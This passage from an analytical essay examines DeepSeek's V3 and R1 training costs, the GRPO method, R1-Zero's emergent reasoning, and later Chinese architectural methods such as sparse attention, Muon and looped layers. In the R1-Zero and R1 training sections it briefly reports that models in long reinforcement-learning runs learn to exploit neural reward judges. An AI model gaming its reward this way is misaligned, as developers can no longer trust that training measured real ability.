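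The workarounds used up to 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for communication, leaving fewer for arithmetic. Slow links also limit how fast a finished model can generate text. Zhao and colleagues calculated that with DeepSeek's connections, V3 could produce at most 67 tokens per second for a user in the ideal case, compared with about 1,200 on Nvidia's newer GB200 system. They had not tested the GB200 figure.

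Regulation also limited the number of chips. DeepSeek designed a network that could connect 16,384 of them but installed just over 2,000 "due to policy and regulatory constraints".

Commentators disagreed about how much of this the chip limits had caused. A few weeks after V3's release, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up Chinese progress by leading engineers to use limited compute more efficiently. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a January 2025 essay arguing for stricter controls, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei denied that the limits were the main cause. He thought DeepSeek simply had very talented engineers and had not been much shorter of resources than American companies.

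The individual methods mostly support Amodei's view. The chip limits explain much of the work on communication, but latent attention, small experts, load balancing and multi-token prediction would have been worth having on unrestricted chips too. The limits may also have had a broader effect, because a company that expects to stay short of chips may put more of its staff on efficiency. A list of methods can't show whether DeepSeek did so.

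### From arithmetic to dollars

The compute for a training run is easy to estimate. For each token, every active parameter takes part in about six operations. Reading the text takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes four. V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

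This figure leaves out the computation attention uses to compare tokens. Zhao and colleagues calculated 250 GFLOP per token, which brings the total to 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Either figure accounts for most of the 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP that Epoch AI estimated for R1, which DeepSeek built on V3.

DeepSeek reported that V3 took 2.788 million hours of H800 time. It assumed a rental price of $2 an hour:

2.788 million hours × $2 = $5.576 million

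On 2,048 chips, that many hours take 57 days.

The number of hours is plausible. Zhao and colleagues measured an average speed of 385 trillion useful operations per second on each chip, about 39% of its rated speed for 16-bit numbers. At that speed, 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations take 2.67 million chip-hours. The remaining 0.12 million are about right for the later stages, in which DeepSeek trained the model to handle longer texts and follow instructions. These figures all come from DeepSeek, so the calculation shows only that they are consistent with each other. Amodei accepted the cost for the sake of argument, but pointed out that outsiders can verify the model's size and can't verify the number of tokens it was trained on.

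The $5.576 million is what it would cost to rent the chips for one successful run. It doesn't include salaries, data preparation, the later training of R1 or the research that came before. According to Patel and colleagues, latent attention alone took a team several months to develop.

Some of that research used a lot of compute. The test model with 229 billion parameters used about 21 billion of them per token and trained on 540 billion tokens. By the same formula, each version took about 2% of V3's compute, so 50 such tests would have used about as much compute as the final run. Some of the work was abandoned, including a logarithmic number format that Zhao and colleagues devised. It was more accurate than the usual 8-bit formats, but converting the numbers could add 50–100% to the time spent on communication.

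### What the $1.6 billion counts

Patel and colleagues published the larger figure, an estimate of the total cost of DeepSeek's servers, on January 31, 2025. They believed the company had access to about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. DeepSeek shared the chips with High-Flyer, the hedge fund it came from, and the two used them for trading, research and serving customers as well as training.

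| Amount | What it covers | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| $5.576 million | Chip time for V3's training, at an assumed rent | DeepSeek |
| More than $500 million | Hardware bought over the company's history, as a safe minimum | Patel and colleagues |
| About $1 billion | 50,000 Hopper chips | Amodei |
| About $1.6 billion | All servers | Patel and colleagues |
| $944 million | Operating those servers | Patel and colleagues |

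The $6 million is the cost of using 2,048 chips, about 4% of DeepSeek's fleet, for two months to train V3. The $1.6 billion is the price of the whole fleet of servers, so it doesn't contradict the smaller figure. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek might not be as disruptive as claimed* nevertheless presented it as undermining DeepSeek's claim of cheap training, and also wrongly attributed the $6 million to R1.

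The two figures agree quite well. If the servers last four years, the $944 million pays for operating them for that time, and the chips are always in use, the total of $2.54 billion comes to about $51,000 per chip, or $1.45 per hour of use. At that price, training V3 would have cost $4.0 million. If the chips were idle half the time, it would have cost $8.1 million. DeepSeek's $5.6 million is between those two amounts.

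The $1.6 billion figure is still useful for estimating how much a company has to own before it can make a model like V3. Patel and colleagues were right that the headline figure was a narrow part of the total. Amodei concluded that DeepSeek's overall spending was "not vastly different" from that of American labs, and guessed that the major US companies had only two to three times as many chips.

That is a much smaller gap than the AI Futures Project estimated when it gave OpenAI five to ten times DeepSeek's share of the world's compute. Part of the difference may come from counting chips instead of computing power. If Patel and colleagues were right about the H800s and H100s, most of DeepSeek's other chips were probably H20s, another chip for the Chinese market, which is good at running models but much slower at training them. The chip count also depends on a single firm's estimate, and Amodei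 warned that he couldn't be certain it was true.

### V3 and the falling cost of training

Training a model of a given quality gets cheaper every year, so V3's low cost would be a breakthrough only if a good American lab could not have matched it at the time. Amodei argued that a good American lab could have.

He compared V3 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had cost "a few $10M's" to train. That figure and DeepSeek's each cover one training run, so they are comparable. He guessed that better methods cut the cost of training a model of a given quality about fourfold a year. DeepSeek trained V3 seven to ten months after Anthropic trained Sonnet, so by his rough calculation a model as good as Sonnet should by then have cost a third or a quarter as much. He judged V3 to be worse than Sonnet, by an amount that would normally halve the cost again. A model of V3's quality should therefore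 have cost about an eighth as much as Sonnet, and he concluded that V3 was "on-trend at best and probably not even that".

Amodei slightly overestimated how much cheaper than Sonnet V3 should have been to train. If costs fall fourfold a year, they fall by a factor of 2.2 to 3.2 over seven to ten months, rather than his three to four. After doubling for the difference in quality, Sonnet should have cost roughly five to six times as much as V3. If "a few $10M's" means $20–40 million, it cost 3.6 to 7.2 times as much, so V3 was about on the trend by his own assumptions.

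The result depends on how fast costs fall, which nobody knows well, so the table repeats the calculation with other rates. Amodei's team published the lowest rate in 2020, and he thought progress had sped up since. The threefold rate is a common assumption, and Anson Ho of Epoch AI later guessed tenfold.

| Assumed annual improvement | Expected ratio of Sonnet's cost to V3's | V3, if the actual ratio was 3.6–7.2 |
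|---|---|---|
| 1.68 times | 2.7–3.1 | Ahead of the trend |
| 3 times | 3.8–5.0 | On the trend or somewhat ahead |
| 4 times | 4.5–6.3 | On the trend |
| 10 times | 7.7–13.6 | Behind the trend |

The calculation also relies on information only Anthropic could know, including Sonnet's cost and some of its test results, and Amodei was writing about a competitor. His judgment of V3's quality matters as much as the rate of progress, since a smaller difference from Sonnet would put V3 ahead of that rate. But he praised the work, calling V3 "the real innovation" compared with R1 and singling out its handling of the KV cache and its use of mixture of experts.

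Epoch AI's article on V3's architecture was more admiring. According to the summary in *1 bookmark for 2025-01-30* (2025), an entry in a personal link log, V3 achieved state-of-the-art results with significantly less training compute than comparable models because of three major architectural improvements. The compute saving is easy to confirm against Llama 3.1-405B, which Meta released five months before V3 and trained on about as much text. Llama needed roughly ten times as much compute, and V3 matched or beat it on most benchmarks. If training efficiency improves fourfold a year, five months would account for a factor of only 1.8.

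So V3 was far ahead of Llama, the best large model whose training was public. Llama is a weak standard, though, because Meta had chosen a dense design years after Google showed that mixtures of experts save compute. American companies that published less had probably made many of the same savings already, so V3 was probably about level with the leading US labs in efficiency and well ahead of what anyone had published. Patel and colleagues took a similar view, noting that V3 beat GPT-4o but that GPT-4o was seven months old by then. They expected costs to fall another fivefold by the end of 2025, but credited DeepSeek with reaching V3's combination of cost and quality first.

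There may be no steady trend to compare V3 with. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a blog post by a writer who disclaims expertise, rejects the exponential rates of both Amodei and Epoch AI. It estimates that better learning algorithms, excluding the Transformer, have made training perhaps ten times as efficient since 2018. If progress comes mainly in a few large steps, a comparison over seven to ten months depends heavily on whether one of them happened in that period.

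Even the least favorable of these readings is hard to reconcile with Aschenbrenner's forecast that American labs would be years ahead in methods by default. A lab years behind could not have trained V3 at anything near that cost. Dean's expectation that Chinese labs would be too far behind to discover anything useful to Americans also looks doubtful, since Patel and colleagues predicted that Western labs would copy DeepSeek's published improvements almost immediately.

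V3 is weaker evidence against the claim that compute decides the lag. Amodei expected American companies to adopt any savings they had not already found and spend the same billions of dollars training better models. If a method makes both sides more efficient by the same factor, the ratio between them in the compute formula doesn't change, so DeepSeek would still have had the same deficit in effective compute.

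## How R1 learned to reason

V3 combined mostly public ideas, so it doesn't show whether DeepSeek could work out something an American company was keeping secret. R1, which DeepSeek built on V3 and released in January 2025, is a better test. Four months earlier, OpenAI had shown that a model could learn to reason at length but had not explained how to train one.

### What OpenAI gave away

OpenAI announced o1 on September 12, 2024. Before answering, o1 writes a chain of thought in which it works through the problem, corrects mistakes and tries other approaches. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) credits this to large-scale reinforcement learning. It reports that accuracy rose steadily with more of this training and with more time to think about each question.

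The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a contest for strong high-school students in which every answer is a whole number. On the 2024 problems, GPT-4o averaged 9%. The o1 preview, which OpenAI released on the day of the announcement, scored 45%. The full o1, which OpenAI held back until December, scored 74%.

OpenAI did not disclose its algorithm, the problems it trained on or how it scored the answers. It published a few sample chains of thought, but users saw only summaries, and OpenAI gave competitive advantage as one reason for hiding the rest. A competitor therefore knew that reinforcement learning worked and roughly what the results looked like, but did not know the method and had no supply of full chains of thought to train on.

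### Rewards that a program can check

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, a number that rates each attempt. For chatbots, developers often get it from a second neural network that predicts which answers people will prefer. For mathematics problems with known answers, a simple program can award 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For programming problems, it runs the code on test cases. Nobody has to write out worked solutions, and the model can reach the answer by any method.

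DeepSeek already had an algorithm suited to such rewards. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO) in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI announced o1. It works as follows:

1. The model generates a group of answers to the same question.
2. A program gives each answer a reward.
3. The algorithm compares each reward with the others in the group to calculate the answer's "advantage".
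4. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

The formula for step 3 is

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose four of 16 answers are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. If 12 answers were right, the advantages would be 0.58 for right answers and −1.73 for wrong ones. The algorithm therefore gives the largest positive advantages to rare successes on hard questions and the largest negative ones to rare failures on easy questions.

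If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. The standard deviation is also zero, so programmers add a tiny number to it to avoid dividing by zero, as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes.

For step 4, GRPO adjusts the model to maximize the group's average of

min(r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A) − β × D

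Here A is the advantage, and r is the answer's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that generated it. The clip function keeps r between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, so making a good answer more than 1 + ε times as likely doesn't increase the objective any further. D measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy, and β sets the penalty for drifting.

Both restraints were loose in R1's training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's full account of the work, gives an ε of 10 for the first round, which allows an elevenfold increase, and a β of 0.001. DeepSeek also replaced the reference copy every 400 steps, so the model could move a long way from where it started.

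### What GRPO saves

GRPO is a simpler form of proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm that calculates advantages with a separate value model. The value model takes an unfinished answer and predicts the reward the finished one will earn. It is usually about as large as the model in training and has to be trained too. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on these methods, lists three sets of weights that PPO holds in memory: the current model, the reference copy and the value model. GRPO needs only the first two.

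Long reasoning also makes the value model's predictions less reliable, because the model may retract in one paragraph what it wrote in the last.

When DeepSeek compared GRPO with PPO on a 16-billion-parameter model, PPO did considerably worse with a common default setting but came close to GRPO after careful tuning. GRPO's main advantage is therefore that it needs less hardware and tuning, although generating more answers per question uses up part of that saving. Like most of the savings in V3, this one would be useful even if chips were not scarce.

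### R1-Zero

Developers normally fine-tune a model on example answers before starting reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's researchers suspected that human examples would limit what the model tried, so they skipped this step when training an experimental model called R1-Zero. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025; Nature version) describes the experiment.

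DeepSeek started from V3's base model, which had learned only to predict text. They gave it a short instruction to write its reasoning first and then its answer, each between its own pair of tags. Half of the reward was for a correct answer and half for using the tags. They didn't use a neural network to judge the reasoning, because models in long training runs tend to find and exploit flaws in such a judge.

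At each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. Over 10,400 steps, it generated about 5.3 million answers, and its average score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers to each problem raised the score to 86.7%.

The answers also grew much longer, although the reward did not depend on length. Words such as "mistake", "verify" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" hardly appeared early in training and became common only after step 8,000. Some of the improvement depended on a manual change. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to about 65,000 tokens, and both accuracy and length jumped.

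R1-Zero was a poor product. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. It was also much worse than the ordinary V3 at tasks the reward didn't measure, scoring 47% to V3's 86% on a test of following precise instructions and 12% to V3's 50% on a test of editing code.

### The four stages of R1

To fix these problems, DeepSeek returned to V3's base model and trained R1 in four stages:

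1. Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples. DeepSeek collected correct, readable solutions from R1-Zero. Human annotators rewrote some in a conversational style, V3 rewrote more in the same way, and people checked the results.
2. Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, as for R1-Zero, with an extra reward for the share of words in the right language. In a test on a smaller model, this reward slightly reduced performance in programming, but it kept the text readable.
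3. Fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples, again from the base model. The model from stage 2 wrote several answers to each reasoning problem, and DeepSeek kept only correct ones, about 600,000 in all. The other 200,000 covered tasks such as writing and translation.
4. Reinforcement learning on both reasoning and general requests. Neural networks judged the general answers for helpfulness and safety. DeepSeek used them for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because with longer training the model learned to exploit them.

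Guo and colleagues tested the model after every stage. The Codeforces column gives a rating in programming contests, and AlpacaEval compares answers to general requests.

| Model | AIME 2024 | Codeforces rating | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 1,444 | 24.7% |
| After stage 1 | 59.0% | 1,534 | 50.1% |
| After stage 2 | 74.0% | 1,687 | 55.8% |
| After stage 3 | 78.1% | 1,746 | 62.1% |
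| R1 (after stage 4) | 79.8% | 2,029 | 87.6% |

R1 scored only two points higher than R1-Zero on AIME, so DeepSeek had reached nearly all of that score without any example answers. The four stages improved programming and general usefulness much more.

R1 was about as good as o1 in mathematics and contest programming. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024 and had a Codeforces rating of 2,029, while o1 scored 79.2% and had a rating of 2,061. R1 was weaker in science (71.5% to o1's 75.7% on GPQA Diamond) and much weaker in factual recall (30% to 47% on SimpleQA). DeepSeek took o1's scores from official reports because it had difficulty accessing the model from mainland China. On AIME 2025, whose problems were too new to be in R1's training data, R1 solved 75% and o1 80%.

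### Passing the reasoning on to smaller models

DeepSeek also used the 800,000 examples to fine-tune six smaller open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9% on AIME 2024, three times GPT-4o's score. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters reached 72.6%.

The researchers then trained the same 32-billion-parameter base model by reinforcement learning instead, for more than 10,000 steps, and it reached only 47.0%. For a model of this size, training on a stronger model's reasoning worked far better than reinforcement learning and took much less computing power.

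This result helps explain why people suspected DeepSeek of copying o1, since a lab with hundreds of thousands of o1's chains of thought could have skipped most of the work. But DeepSeek's student models learned from complete chains of thought, and OpenAI kept o1's hidden.

### The $294,000

The Nature version gave R1's training cost for the first time. DeepSeek again assumed a rent of $2 an hour for each H800 chip.

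| Part of the work | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating the fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

DeepSeek ran 512 chips for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero and about 80 hours to train R1. Together, these runs used about 5% of the chip time that DeepSeek reported for V3. Their cost is in addition to V3's $5.576 million and excludes salaries and the earlier experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model.

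The new stage of training, reinforcement learning, took 512 chips less than two weeks, which helps explain how R1 could follow o1 so quickly. A tenfold shortage of chips matters little at that scale. It would matter more as the leaders put more compute into reinforcement learning, which OpenAI had already found kept raising accuracy.

### Did R1 learn from OpenAI's models?

In January 2025, news media reported that researchers at OpenAI thought DeepSeek had trained R1 on outputs from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek told referees during peer review that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, a reprint of Nature's news report. The company acknowledged that the base model had learned from the web, which contains text written by other AI models.

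*DeepSeek-R1* reports that the base model was trained on ordinary web pages and e-books, some of which contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says it did not add these answers on purpose. It also says the data included a lot of worked reasoning in mathematics and code, which helped the base model produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from.

Those web pages could not have contained o1's long, self-correcting chains of thought because, by DeepSeek's account, the base model's knowledge cutoff is July 2024, two months before OpenAI released the o1 preview. Any OpenAI text in the data therefore came from older models such as GPT-4o, which could solve few AIME problems. That text may still have taught V3 to set out a solution step by step.

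DeepSeek also ran a control experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba released in August 2024, before anyone outside OpenAI could have used o1. After about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the model solved 22.3% of AIME 2024 and 18.1% of AIME 2025, compared with 7.9% and 4.6% for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version. So the method works on a model that was not trained on o1's output. But Alibaba's data may include text from older OpenAI models, which could have helped, and 22% is far below R1's 80%.

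The denial, as Scientific American reported it, covers reasoning examples. R1's other fine-tuning data included part of the set DeepSeek used for V3, and any copied examples in that data could have affected R1's style or general answers. They would not explain its AIME score, since R1-Zero did almost as well without any fine-tuning data.

Outsiders can't check most of this, because DeepSeek did not publish its full training data. In the post *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, a critic of the Nature article objects to the opaque data and the difficulty of reproducing the work. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, one of the article's referees, was more favorable. In *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, he told Science News that DeepSeek had "basically showed its hand", allowing others to verify and improve its algorithms.

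Replication by other labs is a better test than DeepSeek's word, because if they can get strong reasoning from the published recipe, DeepSeek did not need o1's outputs. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, also refereed the paper. He told Scientific American that he couldn't be completely sure R1 had not trained on OpenAI examples, but he thought other labs' replication attempts showed that the recipe was probably good enough without them. Huan Sun of Ohio State University found DeepSeek's rebuttal as convincing as one could expect from any publication.

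*Reinforcement Learning Heats Up*, an article on R1 and Moonshot's Kimi k1.5, describes how both models learned to reason by reinforcement learning at about the same time. Two Chinese companies had therefore followed o1 within months. Both could have copied it, but the method may also have been fairly easy to find once OpenAI had shown that it existed.

DeepSeek's failed experiments also suggest that it didn't have OpenAI's recipe. Its researchers tried rewarding each step of the reasoning instead of only the final answer, but they found it hard to define a step or judge whether it was correct. They also tried Monte Carlo tree search, which had worked for the Go program AlphaGo, but found that text has far too many possible continuations to search. A lab that had the recipe would have had less reason to try these methods.

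V3 was very probably trained on some text generated by OpenAI's models, as are most models trained on the recent web. That text is unlikely to explain R1's reasoning ability. Whether Chinese companies later copied American models is a separate question.

### New ability or existing ability

GRPO can only reward what the model already does at least occasionally. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of 16 answers has a 15% chance of including a correct one (1 − 0.99^16). If it solves the problem once in 10,000 attempts, the chance is 0.16%, and the model almost never gets a useful signal from that problem.

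This suggests that reinforcement learning mostly draws out abilities that the base model has but uses unreliably. Guo and colleagues reached a similar conclusion, writing that base models "inherently have substantial potential for complex reasoning tasks". Their early experiments are consistent with this. Base models with 7 and 16 billion parameters did not improve meaningfully on AIME and tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer, while reinforcement learning began to work well with models of 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters. Qwen2-Math-7B was an exception among the smaller models, perhaps because Alibaba had specialized it in mathematics.

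The distinction between drawing out abilities the base model already had and creating new ones is not sharp. As a model improves during training, it begins to solve problems it almost never solved before, and it can then learn from those solutions. Thousands of these small steps can take it well beyond what the base model could do in practice. To measure how much of R1's ability is new, one would have to give the base model a very large number of attempts at the problems R1 solves and see which ones it never solved. R1 itself did not use all its ability reliably, since it solved 90% of the AIME 2024 problems at least once in 64 attempts but only 79.8% in an average attempt.

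A follower benefits from a cheap reasoning stage only if it has a strong base model. DeepSeek could catch up with o1 for $294,000 because it had just trained V3. A company without such a model would first have had to train one or use someone else's.

### Four months behind

OpenAI had a model roughly as strong as R1 at least four months before DeepSeek released R1, and possibly earlier. The full o1 came out only about a month before R1, but OpenAI had already published results for it in September 2024. R1 scored higher than the September version of o1 on AIME (79.8% against 74.4%) and lower on GPQA Diamond (71.5% against 77.3%).

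R1 also contradicts Aschenbrenner's prediction that Chinese labs would be stuck until American secrets leaked, which he expected to happen no earlier than mid-2025. DeepSeek released R1 months before then. Public records can't rule out an earlier leak, but DeepSeek had published the central algorithm before o1 existed, and nothing in its account of R1 requires leaked secrets. OpenAI's public demonstration of o1 seems to have given DeepSeek enough of a hint.

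## New methods in later Chinese open-weight models

By late 2026, at least three Chinese companies had published substantial new methods and were using one another's. V3 and R1 alone could have been the work of a single exceptional team, since DeepSeek released them within a month of each other. Nathan Lambert, an American researcher quoted by Simon Willison (2025), wrote that some Chinese labs "literally started their foundation model effort after DeepSeek". He thought many Chinese companies had needed only six months to come close to the best open-weight models.

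Most of the new methods reduce the computing resources needed to process long texts, which matters because an agent working for hours may have to keep track of hundreds of thousands of tokens.

### Choosing which text to attend to

When a text doubles in length, ordinary attention does four times as much work, because twice as many tokens each look back at twice as many others. V3's latent attention shrinks what the model stores about each token but doesn't reduce the number of comparisons. DeepSeek Sparse Attention, which the company describes in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), does. Each layer works in two steps:

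1. A small network, the indexer, scores every earlier token for its relevance to the current one.
2. The main attention reads only the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores.

The indexer's score for an earlier token s is

score = Σ wⱼ × max(0, qⱼ · kₛ)

where the qⱼ are short lists of numbers computed from the current token, kₛ is a similar list for the earlier token, and the wⱼ are weights. For a text of L tokens, the main attention's work falls from L² to L × 2,048. At about 131,000 tokens, V3.2's limit, the last token reads one sixty-fourth as many others as before. The indexer's own work still grows with L², but it is cheap because it has few heads and can use 8-bit numbers.

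DeepSeek added the method to an existing model, V3.1. It first trained only the indexer to reproduce the model's existing attention pattern, then trained the whole model on 944 billion tokens with the selection switched on. By the rule of six operations per active parameter per token, this took about 6% of V3's original training compute. The new model performed about as well as V3.1 and scored four points higher on an independent test of long texts.

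Zhipu AI, also known as Z.ai, provided an outside check on the method when it adopted it for GLM-5 in February 2026. *GLM-5* (2026) reports that the company needed only 20 billion tokens to adapt its model, about a fiftieth of what DeepSeek had used, and that the method cut attention computation on long texts by a factor of 1.5 to 2. That is far less than a factor of 64, presumably because the indexer still has to score every token.

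Zhipu AI also tried alternatives that use less compute, including one in which half the layers used only a fixed window of recent text. Even after further training, that model lost 30 points on RULER, a long-text test, at 128,000 tokens. A different small model with DeepSeek's method lost only 0.35 points. Zhipu AI called the method "lossless by construction", which is too strong, since each layer excludes everything outside its 2,048 tokens. GLM-5's base model gained six points on one long-text test and lost three on another.

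The indexer is the obvious next thing to improve. *IndexCache* (2026) points out that its computation becomes significant in long texts because every layer has one. Neighboring layers can share an indexer. *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026) reports that V3.2 showed no statistically clear loss on three benchmarks with a quarter of its indexers. Keeping only one in 32, without retraining, lowered the score on one benchmark by 30 points. In Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2, every four layers that use an indexer share one.

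The general idea of sparse attention came from the United States, where OpenAI researchers published a version with fixed patterns in 2019. DeepSeek contributed a low-compute, learned way of choosing the tokens. The companies known to have adopted DeepSeek's method in large models are Chinese. Other Chinese companies have published their own designs, including *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026), *LongCat Sparse Attention* (2026) from the delivery company Meituan, and *Kwai Summary Attention V2 Technical Report* (2026) from a video company.

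DeepSeek's older latent attention has spread beyond China to A.X K1, a 519-billion-parameter model funded by the Korean government, according to *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026).

### Compression and wider connections in V4

V4 can read a million tokens, about eight times as many as V3.2. At that length even the selection step is expensive, so DeepSeek shortened the text that the model has to search. V4 alternates between two kinds of layer:

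- One kind merges the stored keys and values of every four tokens into one entry, then selects 1,024 entries as V3.2 does. A million tokens become 250,000 entries.
- The other merges every 128 tokens into one entry and reads them all. A million tokens become about 7,800 entries.

Both kinds also read the latest 128 tokens uncompressed, since nearby words usually matter most. DeepSeek estimates in *DeepSeek-V4* that at a million tokens, V4 Pro needs 27% of V3.2's arithmetic for each new token and 10% of its cache, even though it uses more parameters per token. The saving is much smaller on short texts, where attention is a small part of the computation.

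V4 also changes how layers pass on information. In a normal Transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, which later layers read. Researchers at ByteDance, another Chinese company, had proposed keeping several streams and mixing them at every layer. DeepSeek found that training with this design often became unstable. If the mixing made the signal 10% stronger at each of V4's 61 layers, the signal would end up more than 300 times as strong.

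DeepSeek addressed this by restricting the mixing matrices so that every entry is zero or positive and every row and column adds up to 1. Mixing can then average the streams but can't amplify them. V4 has four streams, and with careful programming they make a training stage take 6.7% longer.

Several of V4's methods came from the United States. DeepSeek credits OpenAI for a method that lets an attention head ignore the text when nothing in it is relevant. It also credits OpenAI for capping extreme values inside the experts, which helped to stop V4's training from breaking down. For the final stage, DeepSeek trained its own specialist models in subjects such as mathematics and coding, then taught one model to imitate them all. It cites earlier work on this technique, including work by the American company Thinking Machines Lab.

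### Moonshot's optimizer and attention

An optimizer is the rule that turns the errors a model makes in training into changes to its weights. The usual one, AdamW, adjusts the size of the change for each weight separately. Muon, which the American researcher Keller Jordan and colleagues published in 2024, treats a whole matrix of weights as a unit. Mathematicians can write any matrix M as

M = U Σ Vᵀ

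where U and V contain directions and Σ contains the strength of the change in each direction. Muon replaces M with approximately U Vᵀ, which gives every direction the same strength. A few dominant patterns in the data then can't crowd out the rarer ones. Computing U and V exactly would be slow, so Muon gets close by repeating a short series of matrix multiplications.

Jordan's group had shown that Muon worked in small models. Moonshot adapted it to larger ones, released the improved code with a small model, Moonlight, and then used Muon to train Kimi K2. K2 has 1.04 trillion parameters and uses 32.6 billion per token, according to *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026). DeepSeek adopted Muon for V4 because it helped the model learn faster and more stably, and scaled the updates as Moonshot had.

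Zhipu AI also used Muon, but found that it worked badly with latent attention. On a set of reasoning problems, a test model scored 48.9 with latent attention and 53.3 with an older design. Applying Muon to each attention head separately raised the latent attention score to 51.8. Five months later, Moonshot's announcement of Kimi K3 listed "Per-Head Muon" among the model's new features. Moonshot may have had the idea independently. Either way, three Chinese labs had by then used Muon, an American method, and at least two of them had improved it.

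*Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), from the small US developer Arcee, cites Muon and Moonshot's papers on it. The citations show that Arcee's engineers read Moonshot's work, but not how much of it they used.

Moonshot handles long texts differently from DeepSeek. According to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, each head in a Kimi Delta Attention layer stores one 128-by-128 matrix instead of a growing list of keys and values. For each new token, the head fades parts of the matrix, erases the value stored under a similar key, and writes in the new value. The matrix is the same size after a million tokens as after a thousand, so the computation per token stays constant, but the matrix can't hold every detail of a long text.

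K3 therefore combines both kinds of layer. Its model card lists 69 layers with the new attention and 24 with a version of DeepSeek's latent attention, which can look up exact passages. Only those 24, about a quarter of the total, need a growing cache. According to gmagazine, Moonshot says this makes text generation up to 6.3 times faster at a million tokens.

*Kimi Linear*, Moonshot's paper on the method, presents it as an extension of Gated DeltaNet, which came from researchers at MIT and Nvidia. Moonshot's version gives the model finer control over what it forgets. Songlin Yang, who led the earlier work, also co-wrote Moonshot's paper, so this idea reached China through open collaboration. *Complex KDA* (2026), a study with German, Swiss and European Union funding, in turn analyzes and extends Moonshot's method.

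K3 also has its own alternative to a simple residual stream, in which each layer draws selectively on earlier layers instead of receiving the sum of them all. Citing Moonshot's paper, Sebastian Raschka reports in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that this gives a small but consistent improvement and adds about 4% to the cost of training. He describes K3 as essentially Moonshot's earlier 48-billion-parameter model scaled up 58 times. The one new component compresses the expert layers, using a method Nvidia had already used in its Nemotron 3 Ultra.

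Chinese developers had begun to combine one another's methods by the autumn of 2026. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro, released in November, replaces the 24 latent-attention layers with DeepSeek's sparse attention. Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3-Flash combines Moonshot's delta attention with DeepSeek's sparse attention and four residual streams.

### GLM-5.4's second pass

In *Zhipu Ships GLM-5.4, a Loop Transformer Coding Model With Vision*, Hamza Faisal (2026) explains that GLM-5.4 runs 28 layers of the GLM-5 base model twice for every token. GLM-5 has 80 layers, so repeating 28 of them increases the computation per token by about 35% without adding parameters.

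Zhipu AI says this lets a model with 750 billion parameters match ones with two to three trillion. When the model came out, the only supporting figures were for a model with 30 billion parameters, according to the headline of a Korean report, *즈푸 GLM-5.4, 7,500억 파라미터로 2조~3조급 성능 주장…수치는 30B 모델뿐* (송, 2026). Zhipu AI had not yet published the weights, so outsiders couldn't examine the larger model.

The claim is plausible for coding and mathematics but doubtful for factual recall. More passes give a model more steps in which to work something out, which should help it reason, but no more room to store facts. Factual recall depends on size closely enough that *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses it to estimate how many parameters a model has. For several versions of Kimi K2, all with one trillion parameters, the estimates ran from 0.7 to 1.4 trillion. A looped model probably wouldn't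 know as many obscure facts as a model three times its size. Zhipu AI doesn't seem to regard looping as a replacement for size either. It was also preparing a model with three trillion parameters, expected in December according to Yicai's *AI进化速递* (2026).

Simon Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.4*, noticed that Thinking Machines Lab had released a looped model, Inkling 2 Mini, three days earlier. Neither company could have copied the other's product in three days. Both could build on a public idea, since researchers, including some at Google, had described a looped Transformer in 2018.

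### Larger models and better methods

New methods were only part of the progress. The table applies the same six-operation rule and counts only the first, longest stage of training. The figures for Kimi K2.5 come from *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which now extends into 2026. The compute figure for K2.5 is a minimum because it leaves out any training inherited from K2.

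| Model | Release | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute (FLOP) |
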